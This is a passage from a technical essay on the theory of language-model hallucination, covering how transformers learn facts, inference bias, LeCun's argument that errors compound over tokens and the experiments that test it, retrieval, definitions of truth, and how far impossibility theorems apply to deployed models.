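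These results show that, with enough parameters, the architecture doesn't force errors on facts seen in training. They also suggest why a model so easily makes errors about people it hasn't seen. If we multiply the matrix by the list for a new person, every score is noise, but some answer still has the highest score. In the example, that score would be about 0.4 instead of 1, so a model could in principle use it to decide when to abstain.

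### Learning the question before the name

Nichani and colleagues also analyse how a simplified transformer learns facts such as capitals and presidents. Each fact links a subject (France) and a relation (capital) to an answer (Paris). They prove that training eventually drives the loss to zero, but that the model first goes through what they call a hallucination stage. In this stage, it has learned which answers fit the relation but still ignores the subject, so when asked for the capital of France it names the capital of a random country.

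The theorem requires many more subjects than relations. Each relation then occurs in far more training examples than each subject, and the weights attached to relations grow first. The proof also assumes a simplified form of attention, perpendicular representations for all tokens, and a particular starting point for the weights.

In an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, the loss began at $\ln 32$, or about 3.5, which corresponds to guessing among all 32 answers. It levelled off at $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, and later fell to zero. The theorem requires at least 128 subjects in this setup, so the plateau can occur even when the theorem's conditions are not met. The plateau also occurred with standard attention.

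On birthday questions, a model at this stage would treat everyone the way the hedging model treats the 368 missing people, so it would be well calibrated but almost always wrong.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found the same stages in a more realistic setting. They trained eight-layer transformers with about 44 million parameters on invented biographies similar to Allen-Zhu and Li's, with six details per person. To separate knowledge of the facts from memory of exact sentences, they tested the models on each person with wordings absent from that person's training biographies.

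The models quickly learned how common each answer was, then stopped improving for a long time, and finally began to learn about individuals. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.

Zucchet and colleagues then investigated what changes during the plateau. They saved a model's attention patterns at several points in training and used them to replace the patterns of a new model as it trained. The new model had no plateau when it used patterns from after the first model's plateau. When it used patterns from very early in training, it learned more slowly than with patterns from an untrained model. Early in training, attention goes mainly to the words that indicate the type of detail and less to the name, much as the theorem predicts. During the plateau, the model learns to attend to the name.

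Making some people more common than others in the training data shortened the plateau but slowed learning about the rare ones. Training on a small group first and then on everyone worked better, and the model had learned more by the end.

The stage that the theorem describes ends once the model has learned the facts, and Zucchet and colleagues found another kind of hallucination that begins then. As soon as the models learned about individuals, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the training data. They were less confident than they were about people in the data, but much too confident for guesses. This overconfidence hardly affects the error rate when the question is an unseen person's birthday, but it makes the errors harder to tell apart from knowledge.

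When trained further on new people, the models lost many of the facts they had learned about the original people within a few hundred steps, while learning very little about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped them recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. The models' attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network without attention showed the same behaviour. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that learning new facts corrupts the old ones stored in the feed-forward layers.

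### True and false inferences from the same bias

New facts can also lead a model to draw false conclusions. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on statements about fictitious people. The statements paired five facts with five consequences. One dataset paired the cities where people lived with the languages spoken there, while the others used arbitrary pairs, such as countries with programming languages or sports with music. The training data included the consequence for only 20% of the people, and the models had to predict it for the rest.

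With real cities and languages, the expected answer had an average rank of 0 to 0.13, where 0 is first place. The models also learned most of the arbitrary pairings. Of the 20 results for these pairings, 17 were better than the average rank of 2 that guessing among the five consequences would give, and many were below 1. The exceptions included two models that had to learn the wrong language for each city, which conflicted with what they had already learned.

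Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary inferences hallucinations because the facts don't cause the consequences. But the training data contained no exceptions to the pairings. If a learner knows which programming language some people from a country use, and all of them use Java, Java is the best guess for the others from that country too, unless the learner has a reason to think the pattern is a coincidence. In the experiment, the models relied on such a pattern after very few examples, sometimes only four people per pairing.

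To explain this, Huang and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer. An attention head contains a value matrix and an output matrix, but only their product affects what it can compute, so theorists often replace them with a single matrix. The two versions can represent the same functions, but gradient descent finds different solutions for them. Among solutions that fit the training facts, training a single matrix favours the one with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Training two matrices favours the one whose product has the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which tends to be small when the product's columns follow a common pattern.

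A two-by-two example shows the difference. Alice lives in France and codes in Java, and Raul lives in France.

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in France | 1 | 1 |
| Codes in Java | 1 | $x$ |

The Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{3 + x^2}$, which is smallest at $x = 0$, so the single matrix leaves the entry for Raul and Java at 0. The nuclear norm is $\sqrt{3 + x^2 + 2|x-1|}$, which falls from 2.24 at $x = 0$ to its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$, so minimizing it sets the missing entry to the same value as Alice's.

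In the full model, suppose the correct answer to every training question beats all others by at least 1. Huang and colleagues prove that the expected answer to an unseen question then wins by at least

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\, 1\right\}$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ people in each group have a known consequence and $m_{\text{test}}$ don't. This is 0.5 when the consequence is known for 20% of people and still 0.1 when it is known for only one in 100. Because gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights as the loss approaches zero, even a small lead can become a confident answer. With a single matrix, the lead over the other possible consequences is exactly zero.

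The proof assumes simplified attention that gives the subject and the relation equal weight. Nichani and colleagues also used a single combined matrix in their analysis of training. Combining the matrices matters less for arbitrary facts, which leave nothing to infer, but it would hide the behaviour that Huang and colleagues found. The formula for the lead doesn't depend on whether the pairing is causal, so removing the bias altogether would also remove the correct inference that someone in Paris speaks French.

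### Does every extra token add risk?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made a much broader argument, aimed at any model that generates text one token at a time. In slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposes that each token has a probability $\varepsilon$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

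For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this probability is about 0.37 at $n = 1{,}000$ tokens and about one in 22,000 at $n = 10{,}000$. LeCun concludes that such models "are doomed" without a major redesign. For a birthday, which takes only a few tokens, the formula predicts almost no errors, so it can't account for hallucinations about arbitrary facts.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: every token has the same error probability, errors are independent, and no later token can correct an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. He also stated the assumption explicitly in his September 2025 slides, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

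Whether token errors are independent makes a large difference. If 99% of answers contain no wrong tokens and every tenth token is wrong in the remaining 1%, the average error rate is still 0.001 per token, but 99% of answers are correct, compared with 37% if errors were independent.

The ability to recover matters just as much. A comment on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that a model reasoning step by step can make a wrong estimate and then correct it. If a correct text goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ at each token and a wrong one recovers with probability $c$, the probability of being wrong at any given point approaches

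$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + c}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $c = 0.01$, this is 9%, however long the text gets. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) derives the same expression as a lower bound when the chance of recovery is at most $c$. It also considers an error rate that rises as irrelevant text accumulates in the context, which gives a worse result.

LeCun could reply that a mistake the model can still correct hasn't taken the text outside the set of correct answers, so it shouldn't count towards $\varepsilon$. Under this definition errors are always irreversible, and the exact probability of a correct answer is

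$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that token $t$ is the first fatal error. This holds whether or not errors are independent. It becomes LeCun's formula only if $\varepsilon_t$ stays constant. If it starts at 0.001 and halves after every 1,000 tokens, the probability of a correct answer never falls below about 0.13.

How many answers count as correct also depends on the standard of correctness. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as acceptable if it is within some distance of a reference answer. If a 1,000-token answer can contain up to two wrong tokens, and each token has an independent 0.001 chance of being wrong, 92% of answers are acceptable.

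Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a few key tokens carry most of the risk. With $k$ key tokens, they replace LeCun's formula with

$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Having two error rates changes little by itself. If 90 of 1,000 tokens have an error rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of 0.01%, the probability that every token is correct is again 0.37. The decay slows only if $k$ grows more slowly than $n$ and the error rate of the other tokens falls towards zero. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize both. But one of their main pieces of evidence is that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and a constant share would make $k$ grow in proportion to $n$. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark.

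### Measuring how errors build up

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested these assumptions on a task that requires no outside knowledge or planning. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total.

Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed at about 50% or higher for 69 turns.

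To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history. When they corrected all the earlier answers, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. When they inserted errors, accuracy dropped, and it dropped further as they inserted more. Errors are therefore not independent, since the models made more mistakes after seeing their own. But this particular dependence begins only after the first error, so it makes flawed answers worse and doesn't change the chance that an answer has no errors.

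Other work also finds that errors build on one another. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) measured accuracy on repetitive tasks and found that earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones. Its formula allows accuracy to collapse suddenly around a certain length, rather than decline steadily as in LeCun's argument. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes the effect with an error rate that grows by a constant factor at each step. A rate that started at 0.1% and grew by 0.5% per step would reach about 1.2% after 500 steps. The paper offers this model only as a rough approximation and doesn't fit it to data.

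By contrast, reasoning versions of Qwen3, which are trained to think before answering, were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely continuations, or because the models' earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. Asking ordinary models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the context reduced it.

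Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model could add more than six, not even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120, Claude 4 Sonnet added 432 and GPT-5 added 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and irreversible, 80% accuracy at that length would require an error rate of no more than about 0.01% per step.

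They use LeCun's formula to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that small gains in accuracy per step can allow much longer tasks even if errors compound. Solving the formula for the task length at which a model with error rate $\varepsilon$ per step succeeds with probability $s$ gives $\ln s/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises the length for even odds from 69 steps to 693.

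Miranda proposes to test whether a model that can retry steps rejected by a proof checker follows LeCun's formula or the formula that allows for recovery, but hasn't yet reported results.

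## How far do these results carry over to deployed models?

Researchers who prove impossibility theorems often argue that their results must hold for real systems because real conditions are worse than the ones they assumed. Das and Srivastava write that their conclusions would still hold in more realistic settings and might become stronger. Xu and colleagues reason that the learners they assume are far more powerful than real models, and the world they assume is far simpler than the real one, so real models must hallucinate too. Kalai and Vempala also expect unfamiliar prompts to increase hallucination, but add that the messiness of the real world might lower the minimum rate.

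### When is reality harder?

The argument works if someone in the ideal setting could create the realistic conditions without outside help. For example, a learner with a clean training corpus of birthdays could add errors by replacing 5% of the dates with random ones, then use whatever method works best on dirty data. If that method rarely erred, the learner with clean data would rarely err either. So any limit on learning from clean data also applies to learning from dirty data.

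Calibration complicates even this case. A model trained on the dirty corpus is calibrated to the dirty distribution, but the theorems define calibration relative to a clean $p$. The two distributions differ by at most 0.05 on any set of statements, so the calibration gap in the bound of Kalai and colleagues could be up to 0.05 larger, which would lower the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate by up to the same amount. The actual rate would probably still rise, because the model would repeat some of the wrong dates.

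Changes that add information fail the test. Suppose half of the 368 missing people have a twin among the 632 known ones, and the corpus also records who is whose twin. The singleton rate for birthdays is still about 0.37, but a model can now work out 184 of the missing dates. A calibrated model can therefore lower its hallucination rate to about 0.18. A model that puts all its probability for new birthdays on those 184 dates innovates, in Das and Srivastava's sense, without making errors. Their conclusion fails in this realistic case, which their theorem doesn't cover because the unseen statements are no longer equally likely to be true.

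Real facts overlap in many such ways. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post stating that someone ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. The post implies that this person has eaten at that restaurant. That statement may be new, but making it requires no guessing.

Prompts can make the task harder or easier. Kalai and Vempala mention a prompt that has no true completion because it begins to list the names of fifteen elves from an invented place. But if nine out of ten users asked about the 632 people in the birthday corpus, the hedging model would be wrong only 10% of the time instead of 37%. Whether users' questions are harder than the training text therefore has to be measured.

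Xu and colleagues' theorem covers every computable learner, including the less powerful ones that exist. Their appeal to the world's complexity is weaker, because the theorem shows only that, for each learner, there is some ground truth $f$ on which it fails. Someone could in principle ask a model about that $f$, but a more complicated world doesn't make anyone more likely to do so.

### What retrieval changes

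Retrieval can supply information that the training corpus lacks. Suppose a register holds the 632 known birthdays and 300 of the 368 missing ones. A model searches the register for every question, repeats the date it finds and abstains if it finds nothing. If the search is perfect, the model answers 93% of questions and makes no errors.

If the search returns the wrong person's record 5% of the time, perhaps because two people share a name, the model gives a wrong date for about 4.7% of all questions, including some it could have answered correctly from memory. Searching only for people absent from the training data would reduce the errors to 1.5%, but the model would have to recognise which people those are.

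These rates are far below the hedging model's 37%. They don't contradict any theorem, because several of the theorems have a premise that doesn't hold when a model uses retrieval.

| Result | Relevant premise | Effect of retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | the corpus doesn't show which unseen statements are true | the premise fails for every fact the documents contain |
| Das and Srivastava | the same | a model can state new facts without error |
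| Kalai and colleagues' inequality | training and test prompts follow the same distribution | the inequality can still apply if the documents count as part of the prompt, but the classifier sees them too and makes fewer mistakes |
| Guo and Li | the model judges statements using only its weights | the documents supply the missing memory |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | the learner sees only valid examples | the documents are more valid examples, so breadth is still impossible |
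| Imamura | the model is a program that always replies | a model with a search program is still a program |

Retrieval can't supply facts that no document contains, such as what most people had for lunch. It also replaces the question of whether a statement is true with the easier question of whether the documents support it. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must misreport a document it has been given, because a system that can check its output against the document can discard the mistakes. Models do misreport documents, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which Kalai and Vempala cite, found that this kind of hallucination had fallen more than hallucination without a source document.

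A statement can be supported by a model's source documents and still be false. Michal Karpowicz's *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* proves that a program can check whether the documents support a response without knowing whether the response is true, provided that the response makes finitely many claims and the program can decide what follows from the documents. In one of the paper's examples, the documents cover only Australia's population and largest cities, so "the capital is Canberra" is true but unsupported. In another, a document states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude, so the claim that it boils at 100°C on the summit of Everest is supported but false, since the actual boiling point there is about 70°C.

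### Truth and the training text

The same mismatch affects the theorems. Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a fact as anything the data distribution can produce, so it counts a popular myth as a fact and a true statement that nobody has written as a hallucination. Other definitions treat these cases differently.

| Standard | True but never written | False but often repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Support of the data distribution | hallucination | fact |
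| Kalai and colleagues' valid set | valid | ruled out by assuming error-free data |
| Xu and colleagues' function $f$ | correct if it is the answer $f$ gives | hallucination |
| A fact-checked test | correct | error |

Kalai and Vempala say they could define facts separately from the data distribution without changing their results. This is essentially right for myths, the false statements repeated in a corpus, because the proof counts only falsehoods among unseen statements, so myths can only add to the hallucination rate. But the singleton rate doesn't include repeated myths. If 5% of a large corpus consists of facts that appear once and 2% consists of myths that appear thousands of times, the lower bound for a perfectly calibrated model is about 5%. A model that reproduces the myths as often as the corpus does will have a hallucination rate of about 7%.

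True statements that nobody has written down are a bigger problem when statements follow a rule. For example, a test that counts every new statement as a hallucination would penalise a model for correct arithmetic.

### Open and closed worlds

In logic, the closed-world assumption is that anything missing from a database is false. Defining facts by the support of $p$ applies this rule to the text that could have been written, and Guo and Li apply it to the facts seen in training. Bowen Xu uses the term for a different assumption, that the patterns in the training data continue to hold. The guarantee by Suzuki and colleagues requires a version of Xu's assumption, because users' questions must come from the same distribution as the training questions.

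Bowen Xu argues that a general intelligence can't rely on this assumption, since the world changes and new tasks appear. He distinguishes three sources of error:

- **Change:** a model names Chang'an as China's capital because it once was. He calls this outdated knowledge and doesn't count it as hallucination.
- **False memorization:** a model contradicts something in its training data. He considers this correctable in principle, because there are only finitely many past facts to get right.
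- **False generalization:** a model extends a pattern to a case where it doesn't hold. He considers this inevitable.

Guo and Li's theorem qualifies the second point. A finite list of facts can still exceed a model's memory, so false memorization is correctable only if the list fits.

On the third, Bowen Xu rejects abstention as a solution because a useful machine must go beyond what it has memorised. His example is a system told that $1+1=2$ and $x \times 2 = x + x$, which should be able to work out $1 \times 2$. But this answer follows from the premises with certainty, so the example shows that a system can go beyond what it has memorised without risking an error. The risk arises with inductive conclusions. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed every day and expects this to continue, until the day it is slaughtered. Even in such a case, a model could report that the turkey has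 been fed every day so far, or give a probability for tomorrow, without stating a falsehood.

### An axiom that useful models violate

Karpowicz's main theorem doesn't depend on missing data or a changing world. It treats the components of a model, such as its attention heads, as bidders in an auction that report what they know and receive charges or credits for their influence on the answer. An ideal answer should meet four conditions:

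1. No component gains by misreporting its knowledge.
2. The charges and credits add up to zero. Karpowicz calls this semantic information conservation.
3. Every component with relevant knowledge does at least as well by taking part as by staying out.
4. The answer is the best one that the reported knowledge allows.

The theorem states that no mechanism can meet all four when the components contest the same knowledge. The proof uses a result from economics that fixes the form of the charges once conditions 1 and 4 hold. With two components, the account balances only if

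$$h_1(\theta_2) + h_2(\theta_1) = \Omega(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

where $\theta_i$ is 1 if component $i$ reports what it knows and 0 if it doesn't, $\Omega$ is the total credit the mechanism owes, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ can be any functions. Since each function depends on only one report, the equation can hold only if

$$\Omega(1,1) - \Omega(1,0) - \Omega(0,1) + \Omega(0,0) = 0$$

In a simple case, $\Omega$ is the number of relevant facts in the best answer. If both components store the same birthday, the answer contains it whenever at least one of them outputs it, so the left-hand side is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ and the two sides can't be equal. If they store two different birthdays, the left-hand side is $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$ and the two sides can be equal.

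In this example, the contest is between two parts of a model that encode the same true fact, and the answer is correct. Karpowicz acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show that any output is false, and that the proof never uses condition 3. The obstruction also disappears if the model can give a response that expresses the whole relevant truth, or if honest reporting only has to be a component's best choice on average.

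So the theorem limits real models only if they have a reason to meet condition 2, and it is hard to see one. A second version of the theorem makes this clearer. Suppose two components give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the model averages them to get 0.7. The log loss of the average is 0.357, while the average of the two separate losses is 0.399. Karpowicz's account fails to balance because of this 0.042 difference, but the difference is a benefit of combining forecasts, and a model without it would make worse predictions.

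A third version covers a simplified transformer that adds up its components' scores for each possible next word, and there the imbalance is never zero. In the paper's example, a tiny model correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox", and the imbalance is 5.56. Counting an extra component that gives all six words in the vocabulary a score of zero would raise the imbalance by $\ln 6$, or about 1.79, without changing the output. Karpowicz accepts that the imbalance depends on how one divides up the model and doesn't show whether the answer is correct. The paper also proves that a stricter kind of conservation, under which reasoning adds no usable information, would rule out all meaningful reasoning.

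Karpowicz's opening example doesn't require a falsehood either. A model has information that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but not about how the talks ended, and it can reply with exactly that. Karpowicz counts this as a sacrifice because the user may find the reply unsatisfying, but the model hasn't hallucinated under the usual definition of hallucination as a false statement.

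### When agreement between models counts as evidence

Every theorem about hallucination makes some assumption that is false of real language models. The biologist Richard Levins faced a similar difficulty in 1966 with mathematical models of populations. He proposed studying the same question with several models that simplify in different ways. If they all lead to the same result, which Levins called a robust result, it is less likely to depend on any one simplification.

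Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models proves little if the models share a false assumption. The philosopher Michael Weisberg later argued that one should identify the structure the models have in common, then check whether real systems have it.

Weisberg also distinguished several kinds of idealisation, two of which apply here. Galilean idealisation simplifies a problem to make it tractable, with the intention of removing the simplification later. Kalai and Vempala's omission of prompts can be seen this way, since Kalai and colleagues later added prompts and obtained a similar bound. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the factors that matter most, which fits Kalai and Vempala's aim "to identify a fundamental cause of LM hallucination". A minimalist model can explain why something happens without predicting how often it happens in practice.

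The infinite set of questions in Xu and colleagues' theorem is harder to defend as either kind, because without it the theorem no longer guarantees infinitely many errors.

Several of the theorems are also too closely related to count as independent evidence. Das and Srivastava and, in their work on discovery, Uzunoglu and colleagues all use Kalai and Vempala's framework, so their agreement mostly shows what follows from one set of assumptions. Kalai and colleagues replace the regularity conditions with independent random answers, but they still combine calibration with facts that nobody can infer.

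Guo and Li's setting differs more, because it involves neither missing data nor calibration, and they call the calibrated case "fundamentally different". But they too assume that facts are random and vastly outnumbered by falsehoods. Kalavasis and colleagues don't assume that facts are random, and the difficulty in their setting arises because the training data contains no invalid examples.

These three lines of work agree that a learner without enough data, memory or labelled errors can't cover all the truths while avoiding all errors. Imamura reaches a similar conclusion about what programs can compute. This fairly modest claim has some robustness in Levins's sense, because the shortage is different each time. The stronger claim that language models must hallucinate isn't robust in this way, because it depends on an extra requirement, such as calibration or having to answer, that varies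 from theorem to theorem.

### Could measurements contradict the theorems?

A measurement can show that a proof's premises don't hold for a particular model, though it can't refute a valid proof. Published error rates for chatbots rarely show that the premises fail. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues measured error rates of 28% to 47% for four leading models on SimpleQA. Those rates depend heavily on the test, whose designers selected questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Developers have since released stronger models.

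Error rates of zero would not have contradicted any theorem. Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to a calibrated model that generates text without a prompt, while these models have had post-training and can abstain. Testing the bound would require a base model, its training corpus and a type of fact that really is arbitrary. If 40% of the training examples of that type were singletons, the model's miscalibration were 0.05 and the corpus were large, the predicted minimum hallucination rate would be about 35%. A measured rate of 10% would contradict that prediction. The likely explanation for such a result would be that the facts were less arbitrary than they seemed.

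A perfect score on SimpleQA, even without search, would also not contradict Guo and Li's theorem. At a generous 30 bits per answer, the 4,326 answers take up about 130,000 bits, a negligible fraction of what a model with billions of parameters can store.

The computability theorems are even harder to test. Suzuki and colleagues point out that no numerical simulation can rebut them, because they concern functions that no program can compute. But their own positive theorem is nearly as hard to test, because if a model keeps making errors, one can always say it needed more data or a better algorithm.

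LeCun's formula is easier to refute because it predicts how accuracy should fall as the output gets longer. Experiments by Sinha and colleagues already provide evidence against its assumption that errors are independent.

The other theorems are easier to test through comparisons than through a single error rate. If gaps in the training data cause most factual errors, search should help most with facts that the training text mentions once or never, and much less with facts it repeats often. If search helped equally with both, missing data would be a poor explanation. By contrast, making a model larger should reduce errors on facts it has seen but not had room to store, without helping it guess the birthday of someone who never appeared in its training data.
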